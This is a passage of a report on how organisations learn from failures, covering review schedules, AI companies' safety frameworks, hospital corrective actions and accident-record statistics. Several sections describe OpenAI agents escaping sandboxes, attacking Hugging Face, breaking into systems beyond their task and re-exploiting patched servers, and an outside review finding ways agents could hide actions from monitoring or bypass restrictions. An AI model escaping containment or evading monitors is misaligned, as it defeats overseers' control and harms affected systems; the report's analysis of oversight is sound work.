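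The formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the fault, which is often too optimistic. If the same people ask the same questions each quarter, they will probably miss the same things. More frequent reviews will not catch the kinds of fault that the review never examines, and the organisation would do better to change the questions or bring in somebody new.

Event-triggered reviews have the opposite problem, because they depend on a fault producing a warning sign and on somebody recognising it. Suppose that this happens at random, once a year on average for each fault. An organisation that relied on warnings alone would take 12 months on average to find a fault. If it also held quarterly reviews that each caught half the remaining faults, the average would fall to about 3.3 months, which is shorter than with either method alone.

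Some faults develop too quickly for scheduled reviews. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face three days after reaching the internet. Even a perfect weekly review would probably have come too late. Only continuous monitoring, with someone ready to act on it, could have dealt with the problem in time.

### For and against fixing the date

The main advantage of a schedule is that a review happens without anyone having to decide that an incident has occurred. If OpenAI had required every research team to bring anything odd to a monthly meeting, staff might have connected the warnings of May and June 2026, but they could also have decided that everything was routine.

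Scheduling reviews in advance can make it easier to speak up. A nurse who asks for a special review of a colleague's mistake may seem to be accusing the colleague, but she can mention the same mistake at the usual monthly meeting without having asked for the meeting. A fixed date also sets aside time to review near misses, which managers may never do if they wait until work is quiet.

Scheduled reviews also cover work that went well, as the debriefs in Ellis and Davidi's experiment did. An organisation that reviews only incidents will rarely examine its successes.

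The most common objection to scheduled reviews is that they become a formality. If a committee has to meet even when it has nothing to discuss, people start to prepare the same slides each time, and managers count the meetings. The medical conferences in Pierluissi's study show how easily other material can fill the hour. A review is harder to treat as a formality when a patient has just been hurt.

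Scheduled reviews can also delay repairs, even though they are meant to find faults sooner. Someone who notices a fault in January may wait until the March meeting to raise it. Organisations can avoid this fairly easily by making clear that nobody should hold an urgent problem for the next review.

Backlogs are harder to avoid. If each quarterly review produces 12 corrective actions and the organisation completes nine a quarter, it will have 24 unfinished actions after two years. More frequent reviews would make the list grow faster. By then, reviewers may be spending most of their time on old actions, and staff will have learned that raising a problem mostly adds to the list.

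These objections apply less to a review that can be short or cancelled. A ward might fix a monthly date, spend ten minutes asking whether anything has changed, and continue only if something has. But somebody then has to judge whether there is anything to discuss, which is part of the problem the schedule was meant to solve.

### Review dates in AI safety frameworks

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish frameworks describing how they assess the risks of their most capable AI models. All three commit to reviews at fixed intervals, but they differ in what they review and in what would prompt an earlier review.

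Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. The company must also discuss noteworthy departures from the practices it described last time, safety goals it failed to meet, and decisions to use certain powerful models internally between reports.

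Anthropic publishes an extra analysis between Risk Reports when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of discovering that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating AI research. An incident alone does not require an extra analysis. If a model it had already analysed escaped from a sandbox, for example, Anthropic would have to publish one only if the escape led it to think the model much more dangerous than before.

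This policy is limited to catastrophic risks, and Anthropic may handle ordinary incidents under other procedures. In July, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to audit its own evaluation runs, without waiting for its next Risk Report, and find three breaches. But the earliest breach had occurred in April, and a thorough quarterly audit of the same records would have found it by the end of July even if OpenAI had never had an incident.

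Anthropic also updates its board every quarter on staff reports that the company may have broken the policy. About once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that every Risk Report came out on time without judging whether the reports were right. Separate external reviews assess the reasoning in the Risk Reports, but Anthropic requires them only in certain cases.

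Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for evaluations every three months. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It said the extra time had improved them, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush.

As a rough estimate from the formula above, if the quarterly evaluations would have caught half of the relevant problems, the six-monthly ones would have to catch 80% to find problems equally quickly. Better evaluations might manage that, but models can also change a great deal in six months. The same first-year review also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities. Anthropic discovered this by checking its work against its own policy, rather than through an accident.

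Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, more than an annual review would require. It made some of the changes after readers pointed out unclear wording. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes quickly, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept a promise or replaced it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic publishes dated safety goals and says that missing them would reflect poorly on it, but does not treat them as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that one goal, concerning the company's own search for ways round its safeguards, was complete on 6 October 2026, ahead of its deadline of 1 January 2027.

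Google is less specific about what it must produce. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google commits to reviewing the document at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. A serious incident could meet that condition, but Google would decide whether it had. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the document, criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google has published each new version seven to nine months after the last, so the annual deadline has not forced these updates.

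Google has a sensible way of dealing with the gap between assessments. It sets an "alert threshold" somewhat below each level of capability that it considers dangerous, to warn the company if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If models start to improve faster, Google can run the warning tests more often or lower the threshold. This works only for abilities that Google has thought to test, and those probably would not have included agents using a package server as a message board.

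OpenAI combines scheduled reviews with updates prompted by events. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, commits the company to assessing the framework at least every 12 months. The company also decides every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It can decide against an update if, for instance, the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or it plans to release a more capable model within a month. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, a serious incident can also lead to an update.

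OpenAI's wording is weakest on what happens after an incident. It commits to investigating the root cause and working towards longer-term solutions, but says only that it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record the lessons and deal with unfinished actions. The retrospective is therefore optional even though the routine assessment is compulsory, which seems the wrong way round, at least for serious incidents.

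After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI did much more than this wording required. It promised to take the review to its safety committee and advisory group, and later published a long technical report. It also decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. The existing version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated from April 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported the decision 16 months later, in August 2026.

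OpenAI was responding to both the breach and Astra's hacking ability. Tests of that model might have led to a rewrite even if no agent had escaped.

OpenAI's newer safety reviews take place before a model moves from one stage to the next, so they cannot fall behind when development speeds up, as six-monthly reviews can. But a model may spend a long time at one stage, and the July breach happened entirely within the research stage. Reviews between stages would need to be combined with something that operates during each stage.

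Companies can also make changes without waiting for a scheduled review or an incident. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safety measures. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He may have meant no new incident, since it is hard to believe that the summer's events had no influence. Either way, a policy that allowed changes only after scheduled reviews or incidents would have made this decision harder.

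OpenAI is now piloting a more continuous form of outside review, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 16 November 2026). Embedded assessors can ask about an odd result on the day they hear of it. They may also get used to how the company works, as Tyre and Orlikowski's users did with their new technology, so it could be worth replacing some of them on a fixed date.

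## How findings become lasting changes in practice

After investigators finish, someone still has to pay for the change, make it, and check that it worked. Reviewers found in 1998 that the sea walls at Blayais were too low. EDF scheduled a repair but then postponed it, and the walls were still too low in December 1999.

### One finding from report to closure

In the invented example of the morphine overdose, investigators found that nobody was responsible for keeping the pumps' menus consistent with the bags the hospital bought. Suppose the hospital wants to act on this finding.

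The team first needs a recommendation specific enough that others could tell if it had not been carried out. "Improve communication between purchasing and the wards" is too vague, because one email would satisfy it. "Purchasing releases no morphine bag of a new strength until engineers have added that strength to the pumps" is much better, because an auditor could find a bag that was released too early.

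The recommendation then needs an owner. *RCA²*, the 2015 guide to root cause analysis, advises hospitals to give each action to a named person rather than a committee. The choice is awkward here because the head of purchasing can't give orders to the engineers, and the chief engineer can't hold up a delivery. The owner probably has to be the chief operating officer, who manages both but has less time than either. The guide also recommends that the chief executive or another senior manager approve or reject each action and give the team a reason for any rejection.

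Three months might be a reasonable deadline for changing the purchasing software. Patients will need morphine before then, so the hospital also needs an interim measure. A pharmacist could take each new batch to the ward and set the pumps with the nurses. That arrangement should have an end date too, or it may become permanent.

People often overlook the continuing work that a new rule requires. Suppose a hospital requires engineers to update its pumps whenever bags of a new strength arrive. If this happens 20 times a year and each update takes ten hours, the rule will take 200 hours a year, or about a ninth of a full-time job. Staff won't feel this workload until a shortage, when the new bags are in the storeroom and the engineers are busy.

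Once the engineers have installed the block, they should try to release a mismatched bag and confirm that the software prevents it. This tests the block, but not whether patients are getting the right dose. To check the dose, staff could compare the label with the setting on a random sample of running pumps. *RCA²* calls for a measure of this kind, with a defined numerator and denominator, a sampling plan and a date.

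The sample has to be large enough to rule out a high rate of mismatches. If staff check 30 pumps and find no mismatches, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, because a 10% rate would produce 30 correct pumps in a row about 4% of the time. If they check 300 and find none, the true rate is unlikely to be above 1%. When no mismatches are found, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

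Finally, someone has to close the action. Many tracking systems let the owner do this, and an owner may reasonably think the job is done once the rule is in force. It would be better for someone else to close it after seeing the results from the pumps. Similarly, the NTSB decides for itself whether the response to one of its transport safety recommendations is adequate. It can close a recommendation as "unacceptable action" when it stops waiting for an adequate response, even though the problem may remain.

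### The action hierarchy

*RCA²* ranks corrective actions in three levels, using a scheme from the US veterans' hospitals. The ranking is based largely on how much an action relies on people remembering to do the right thing.

Stronger actions mostly change the equipment, the building or the process so that the error becomes difficult or impossible. They include forcing functions, design features that stop someone from continuing until a condition is met. Intermediate actions include checklists, software improvements, extra staff and removing packages that look alike. Weaker actions include warnings, new policies, ordinary training and double checks.

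After the overdose, the hospital could take a stronger action by buying pumps that scan the bag and will not start if the setting is wrong. Adding the bag's strength to a checklist would be an intermediate action. Emailing nurses a reminder to read labels would be a weaker one, as would asking a second nurse to check the pump, which the hospital already did.

Some of the rankings are less obvious. The guide ranks simulator practice with regular refreshers as an intermediate action, even though it is training. It ranks "tangible involvement by leadership" as a stronger action, although this does not physically prevent errors such as hanging the wrong bag. The reason may be that leaders can get the other changes made.

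Under the guide, each review should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. Hospitals can still use weaker actions, which are often needed to support the others. For example, nurses would need training to use new pumps.

### What hospitals recommend

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) examined 302 analyses that one US academic medical centre carried out over eight years. All concerned events serious enough for the hospital to report to the state. Only 106 of the analyses proposed solutions, for a total of 731. The most common were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reinforcement of existing policy (15.2%). Several types of event recurred during the period even though the hospital had already analysed them.

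*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert and colleagues, 2018) covers all 227 analyses of the most serious events in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. An expert classified the 1,137 recommendations using the criteria used by the veterans' hospitals, and rated 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. Of the 227 analyses, 165 contained no strong recommendation.

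All the recommendations were weak in only 31 of the Victorian analyses (14%). The other 86% would therefore have met the minimum in *RCA²*, which suggests the minimum is not very demanding.

Both studies describe what teams recommended, not what hospitals did or whether patients were safer afterwards. The repeated events in Kellogg's hospital might mean the solutions were too weak, but a large hospital will see some surgical complications every year whatever it does. "Process change" could also include anything from a new form to a complete redesign.

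Still, teams have understandable reasons to favour weak actions. A ward team can rewrite a policy itself, but it needs other people's money and consent to replace the pumps. If the hospital judges teams by how many actions they close on time, they have a further reason to choose a new policy, because they can finish it quickly.

### Does the ranking measure anything?

The main objection to the hierarchy is that it ranks types of action without measuring their effect. The ranking rests mostly on reasoning about how people make mistakes, not on trials comparing a redesign with a checklist for the same hazard.

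Two actions of the same type can have very different results. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues reported that the rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, a change that could easily be due to chance. Both studies compared death rates before and after checklists were introduced, so other changes may have affected the results. But the checklist's place in the hierarchy was the same in both studies, so it can't explain why their results differed.

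An action that ranks low may also work well in some settings. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes preliminary experiments with the software and standing instructions that it uses for Codex, its coding agent. The instructions resemble a reminder, because they tell the model to stay within bounds. With both in place, the model's tendency to break into systems outside its task could fall to less than 1% of the baseline. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and changed the software along with the instructions, so the instructions may account for only part of the drop. Relying on instructions alone would also be risky with a model that is good at finding ways round obstacles.

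Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2018) raised a broader version of the objection in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, questioning whether hospitals can simply import such a ranking from industry, where engineers have more control over the work.

I think the hierarchy of strong and weak actions is useful as a first guess. When a team chooses its actions, it has no data on their effects, and a pump that won't start when set unsafely is probably more effective than an email. Once there are measurements, they should replace the guess. A rise in a hospital's share of strong actions shows that it is choosing differently, but doesn't yet show that patients are safer.

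### Announced, installed, tested, verified

The strength of an action also matters little if nobody has carried it out. Four stages are easy to confuse. An organisation first announces a measure, then installs it. It may also test whether the measure works, and outsiders may verify this with their own checks if they have enough access to discover any failure.

The table applies the hierarchy and these stages to the main measures OpenAI announced after the Hugging Face breach. The rankings are this report's own judgements, and others could reasonably disagree with some of them. The stages are based on what was public by December 2026.

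| Measure | Rank | Furthest stage on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet access for frontier models in training | Stronger | Tested by OpenAI, which found ways out and says it repaired them |
| Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code | Stronger | Tested by OpenAI, whose agents escaped from some of them before repairs |
| Automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions | Intermediate | Outsiders examined an earlier version but have not verified the repairs |
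| Tools for halting evaluations quickly | Intermediate | In development in August, with unspecified improvements by October |
| Pausing work within 30 minutes unless an alert is false | Weaker | Announced, with no published test |
| Rules on what to escalate and who can pause work | Weaker | Announced, with details still unfinished in August |

OpenAI's list contains more strong measures than most of the hospital analyses, partly because software companies can change their own systems, whereas hospitals usually have to buy their pumps from outside suppliers.

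The 30-minute rule ranks low because it is a policy and depends on someone being willing to stop an expensive experiment in the middle of the night. If OpenAI completes its plan to end evaluations automatically when staff don't respond, that part of the rule will become a forcing function and move to the top level.

The table leaves out OpenAI's plan to train its models to behave better because it doesn't fit well in the hierarchy. Training nurses ranks low because they forget, get distracted and change jobs. Training a model changes the model itself, which is more like redesigning a pump, but engineers cannot inspect a trained model the way they could inspect a pump.

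OpenAI deserves some credit for its own tests, mainly because they produced unwelcome results. A company that wanted only reassurance would probably not have looked so hard or published what it found. According to a statement in ETV Bharat, OpenAI has reserved substantial computing power for continuous tests of this kind, so testers should not have to compete with researchers for all their computing time.

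Even so, the company chose the tests, judged the results and decided when to restart. Its agents could miss a weakness for the same reason its engineers did, particularly if both started from the same description of the system.

### METR and Redwood's review

The best outside check of OpenAI's monitoring so far is a pilot review that METR and Redwood Research published in October 2026. It was separate from their investigation of the breach. Each organisation sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

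METR found a flaw in OpenAI's internal monitoring system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. It also found a way Codex agents could, in principle, bypass their restrictions and do anything the person running them was allowed to do. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents.

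OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. Outsiders have confirmed that the vulnerabilities existed, but METR and Redwood said that they had not verified the fixes, which only OpenAI has confirmed.

Nothing in particular suggests that OpenAI's claim is false. But in July the company had also patched the flaw it knew about in its package server, and the agents found another within two days. A useful retest would check that the old exploit fails and then give somebody time to look for a new one. OpenAI's claim also covers only flaws that affect production safeguards, and leaves open whether the reviewers found others.

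In the review, METR and Redwood also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If monitors caught 90% of the dangerous actions in eligible traffic, and such actions were equally common in the rest, the monitors would catch between 68% and 85% of all dangerous actions. That share would be lower if agents took dangerous actions more often in unmonitored traffic.

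These estimates describe the system on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it during the review, so coverage may now be much better. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it removed. The reviewers said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

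METR may be able to check the repairs. It is one of the four groups now assessing OpenAI from inside and will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Critics think the new arrangement is too narrow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo Research, another of the assessors, without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that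 no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

How much the limits matter depends on what the assessors want to verify. To check a patch, they mainly need the code and permission to attack it. To find out whether staff pause an experiment when an alert goes off, they need records of past alerts and candid conversations with the people on call. Those people may be reluctant to talk if the company has to be told first.

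### How a change can fail after adoption

A measure that passed its tests can later stop protecting anyone. People may never use it, even when their records suggest they do.

*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy and colleagues, 2012) shows that records can overstate how well staff follow a checklist. A children's hospital recorded that staff had completed the part before the first incision in 100% of cases. When the researchers watched 142 operations, staff never completed all 13 items, and on average they completed about four. Directly observing a random sample of operations would reveal this failure, as the coverage estimate did for OpenAI's monitors.

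People also work around measures that get in their way. Many hospitals have nurses scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and on the drug, which should catch a mismatch. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel et al., 2008) identified 15 types of workaround, such as sticking copies of patients' barcodes on carts or doorjambs. Nurses had practical reasons, including unreadable wristbands, flat batteries and emergencies. They overrode the system's alerts for 10.3% of the medications they charted. Hospitals should track overrides by ward and cause, but they also need to observe how nurses scan, because a copied barcode is logged as a normal scan.

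A change can work as intended and still move the risk elsewhere. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it cause bleeding. Doctors dropped the order 57% of the time with the new alert, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had delays in treatment they needed. The alert was a forcing function, the type of change that ranks at the top of the hierarchy, and it would have looked like a clear success if the hospital had counted only the dangerous combinations. The hospital also needed to count delayed treatments.

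Finally, an organisation under pressure to produce may drop a safety measure, often through a series of exceptions. In 1985, after finding serious damage to the seals in a space shuttle booster, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which required managers to resolve the problem or formally waive the constraint before each flight. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that the booster project's manager had waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last launch, and that senior officials did not know. The commission also described strong pressure to fly more often, though this may not explain every waiver, since engineers had offered technical arguments that the damage was acceptable.

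Someone outside the project who received a count of waivers would have seen the pattern well before the sixth. The same measure would suit OpenAI. Its August plan lets some research workloads fetch live web pages "on a case-by-case basis", and the company later said that its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If exceptions increase whenever a release is near, the restriction is weakening, even if the written policy has not changed.

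## Whether accident records show that organisations learn

Studies of debriefs and corrective actions mostly measure what people do. To find out whether organisations go on to have fewer accidents, researchers use records that cover a whole industry over many years, because three hundred airlines together may have enough serious accidents to reveal a trend that a single airline's records could not.

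In most of these studies, organisations fail less often after earlier failures, which may mean that they learned from them. The pattern is hard to interpret, partly because one common test for learning also gives positive results on random numbers.

### How researchers test for learning

Suppose a researcher has a list of every rocket launch by every organisation, in order, and knows which ones failed. She wants to know whether an organisation's past affects the risk on its next launch. A simple version of her model would be:

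risk of failure = *a* + *bS* + *cF* + *dO* + controls

Here *S* is the number of the organisation's earlier successes, *F* the number of its earlier failures, and *O* the number of failures at other organisations. She estimates *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from the data. If *c* is −0.002, the risk on the next launch is 0.2 percentage points lower for each past failure, which she would interpret as the organisation learning from its own failures. A negative *d* would suggest that it also learns from failures at other organisations.

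The controls account for things that could change the risk without any learning, such as the year and the organisation's size. Without a control for the year, an organisation that bought better engines as they came on the market would seem to have learned from its crashes.

This model gives a failure in 1960 as much weight in 2000 as one in 1999. Many researchers therefore let experience decay:

*K*(*t*) = *λK*(*t* − 1) + new experience

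*K* is the organisation's stock of knowledge, and *λ* is the share of it that survives from one period to the next. If *λ* were 0.9 a month, for example, half of a lesson would be lost in under seven months without reinforcement, and 0.9¹², or about 28%, would remain after a year. If each drill fully restored the lesson, it would fall to about 28% between yearly drills, but only to about 73% between quarterly ones.

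Researchers usually can't observe what an organisation knows, so they choose the value of *λ* that best predicts its later performance. Some assume a value instead. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) fixes the rate at which rocket makers' know-how decays, then uses the model to study mergers and government contracts. That is reasonable for its purpose, but its results are not evidence that launch companies forget at that rate.

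A single decay rate also doesn't account for differences in how long lessons last. A pilot may forget a warning within months, but a redesigned part keeps working until it wears out or someone replaces it.

### Rockets

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai published the best-known study of this kind in 2010. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426, or about one in eleven, failed. The industry therefore had far more failures to learn from than airlines do, and launch failures are very hard to hide.

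Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later. Winnipeg Agilist (2012), a software blog, adds that failures at other organisations helped too, while the effect of past successes was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Madsen and Desai said that organisations might still learn from success in other settings, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

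They also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, an organisation would take almost six years to lose half of what it learned from a failure, but less than eight months to lose half of what it learned from a success. They suggest that after a failure people investigate, write down the reasons and assign responsibility, whereas after a success they mostly move on.

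The percentages describe how much weight last year's failures and successes should get in predicting this year's. They are only indirect evidence of what launch teams remembered, which nobody tested. If past successes have almost no effect on later launches, it is hard to estimate how fast that effect fades, so the 34% deserves less confidence than the 89%.

Most of these launches carried satellites rather than people. Losing a satellite is expensive but may not injure anyone, so the study is better evidence about reliability than about safety.

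### Airlines

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked what kind of accident airlines learn most from. They collected all 1,346 accidents and serious incidents that 310 US airlines reported between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes into 23 categories. Aviation's "incidents" include many events that this report calls near misses.

Two examples show how much the number of causes varied between accidents. In 1995 a Delta flight attendant was seriously injured in turbulence, and the only cause was that she had not sat down when the pilot told everyone to. A 1997 accident on a Southwest aircraft had six causes. Birds flew into an engine, and the pilot rejected the take-off improperly. A flight attendant then ordered an evacuation without telling the captain, consulting the other attendants or finding out where the suspected fire was. The airline had also failed to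 train all its crew members together. There was no fire, but one passenger was seriously hurt.

To measure variety, Haunschild and Sullivan used an index that rises with the number of different causes and with how evenly they are spread:

variety = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of causes in category *i*. An accident with a single cause scores 0. One with two mechanical faults and a pilot's error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot's error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. For each airline they combined the previous three years, giving the most recent year full weight, the year before two-thirds and the earliest one-third.

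Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer such events afterwards. The average rate was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures. A one standard deviation increase in the variety of causes within each event was associated with a rate 0.88 lower (about 22%), and the same increase in variety across all an airline's events with a rate 1.66 lower (about 41%).

The number of past events mattered much less. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with only about 0.2 fewer later events per 100,000 departures. Repeating one type of error did not generally make that type rarer, except in accidents with a single cause, where airlines with more past errors of a given type had fewer of them later.

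Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied causes push an airline to analyse its accidents more deeply. An executive told them about two accidents at his airline within a year. In one, a pilot took off without having his aircraft de-iced. In the other, mechanics who had fixed an engine warning light forgot to replace some covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline noticed that everyone involved had been hurrying to depart on time. If both had been icing accidents, the airline might have blamed careless pilots and investigated no further.

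This is plausible, and airlines whose accidents had varied causes did go on to have fewer pilot errors. But an airline whose accidents keep having the same cause probably has a fault it hasn't fixed, so it will have more of them, while an airline whose accidents all have different causes may just have been unlucky. The second airline would then have the better record in later years even if neither had learned anything.

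The benefit of variety also depended on the type of airline. Specialists, which fly one or a few types of aircraft (as Southwest does), benefited, but generalists, the large major carriers, did not. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest this is because large, complicated organisations are already overloaded with information and have more internal politics. Alternatively, generalists already had much more varied accidents, so a little more variety may have made no difference.

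### Railways, and learning that comes and goes

Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin (2007) studied the accident costs of large US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railway's accident rate with the rate it aspired to, based on its own past and on other railways' records. A railway benefited more from its own experience when its accident rate was close to that level, and more from other railways' experience when its rate was well above or below it.

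A railway doing about as well as it expects has little reason to look beyond its own methods, while one doing much worse may stop trusting them and look at what others do. But Baum and Dahlin measured accident costs per mile operated, so one very expensive derailment could count for more than many small ones.

In all these models, organisations forget at a steady rate. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015), which draws on drug companies, instead describes organisations alternating between the two. A serious error turns an organisation's attention to safety. As time passes without another, attention returns to other goals, such as bringing out new products, and the organisation becomes more vulnerable to the next serious error.

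An organisation can remind people who are forgetting an accident, but another training course won't help much if managers remember it and now care more about the schedule. In that case, somebody may need the authority to overrule the managers.

### Whose failures teach most?

| Study | Setting | Own experience | Other organisations' or people's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Desai | Orbital launches | Failures helped, with no clear effect of successes | Failures helped |
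| Haunschild and Sullivan | US airlines | Past events helped slightly; varied causes helped specialists | Industry experience helped generalists only |
| Baum and Dahlin | US freight railways | Helped most when results were close to aspirations | Helped most when results were far from aspirations |
| KC, Staats and Gino | Heart surgeons | Successes helped, failures did not | Failures helped |

The last row comes from a 2013 study by Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino. Surgeons did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures, which is nearly the reverse of the result for rockets. Journals have retracted some papers by Gino, who also worked on the Wipro reflection experiment, but the 2013 study is not one of them.

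The two results may be compatible. A surgeon whose patient dies can blame the patient's condition and avoid thinking about her own part in the death, but she has no such reason to excuse a colleague. A space agency that loses a rocket has to hold an inquiry. Another possible explanation for the surgical result is that weaker surgeons have more failures both before and after any given operation.

Learning from others is attractive because an organisation can improve its practice without first having an incident itself. Anthropic did this when it audited its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed a breach. But organisations often have the information and don't use it. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them. Both airlines flew Concorde, so the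 recommendation was directly relevant to Air France.

### Learning in random numbers

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, noticed that studies of accident records usually find learning, whereas researchers who watch people at work, such as Tucker and Edmondson, who studied nurses, usually find very little. Bennett and Snyder suspected that the statistical methods partly explained the difference, so they tested the methods on made-up data in which no learning was possible.

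In a hypothetical series of 1,000 launches, each has a 1% chance of failure whatever happened before. If we group the launches by how many failures came before them, the first group runs from the first launch through the first failure, the second from the next launch through the second failure, and so on. Each complete group has one failure, which comes after all of that group's successes.

When the model includes both past successes (*S*) and past failures (*F*), it estimates that successes make failure more likely, because among launches with the same number of past failures, the one that fails always has the most past successes. The true risk is constant while both counts keep rising, so the model must offset this effect by estimating that past failures reduce the risk. The result looks like complacency after success and learning after failure, although the data are random.

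In one made-up dataset, each past failure appeared to cut the risk by 3.1 percentage points, about three times the true risk of 1%. A second problem is that running totals of past results drift instead of settling around an average, so the usual thresholds for statistical significance don't apply. In Bennett and Snyder's simulations, the standard test found a false effect about half the time or more, whereas a sound test should do so about 5% of the time.

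Bennett and Snyder then studied US liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. With the standard method, transplant centres seemed to learn a great deal from patients' deaths. But when they replaced the real deaths with random ones, the apparent learning was about twice as large.

Some researchers recommend counting only failures, or only successes, within a fixed number of recent attempts. When they tried this on 111,619 transplants, they found no sign of learning. The average risk of dying within a day of surgery was about 1.1%, but if one patient did, the next patient at that centre was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day. The estimate is imprecise, and two such deaths may share a cause, such as a tired team.

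This test would not detect learning at a centre that reformed slowly but well. It measures improvement within the next ten operations, but a hospital might take a year to investigate a death and change its procedures.

The criticism applies most directly to the rocket study, which counted both successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse its data, and they say other features of a study may reduce the problem. They also list the airline study among those with a similar design. But Haunschild and Sullivan used a fixed three-year window, which should help, and their main result concerns the variety of causes rather than the number of accidents. For the airline study, the doubt about unlucky airlines seems more serious than this criticism.

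### What else could lower an accident rate

Even with a sound statistical test, accidents can become rarer for reasons other than learning.

Accidents tend to fall after an unusually bad year, even if the organisation has learned nothing. Suppose 100 identical airlines average two accidents a year each. By chance, about five of them will have five or more in a given year. The following year those five will average two again, a fall of over 60%, and each will probably credit its new safety programme. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that it cannot explain why repeated errors became rarer only in accidents with a single cause, since luck should affect other accidents too. Their argument answers the objection for this result, but not for all the others.

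Better technology could also explain the fall in accident rates. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86. Over the same period airlines replaced propeller aircraft with jets, and other carriers' records improved as well. Controlling for the year removes changes that affect all airlines equally, but an airline that buys new aircraft sooner than its rivals will still look like a better learner. If it bought them because of an accident, the purchase was arguably a form of learning.

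Regulation creates a similar difficulty. After a crash, the FAA may inspect the airline more closely or require all carriers to install new equipment. If accidents then fall everywhere, the whole improvement will appear as an effect of time in a study that controls for the year, even though it came from what the industry learned from a particular crash. These studies can therefore understate learning as well as exaggerate it. Haunschild and Sullivan accept that their measure of industry experience combines technology, regulation and lessons from other airlines, and that they cannot separate the three.

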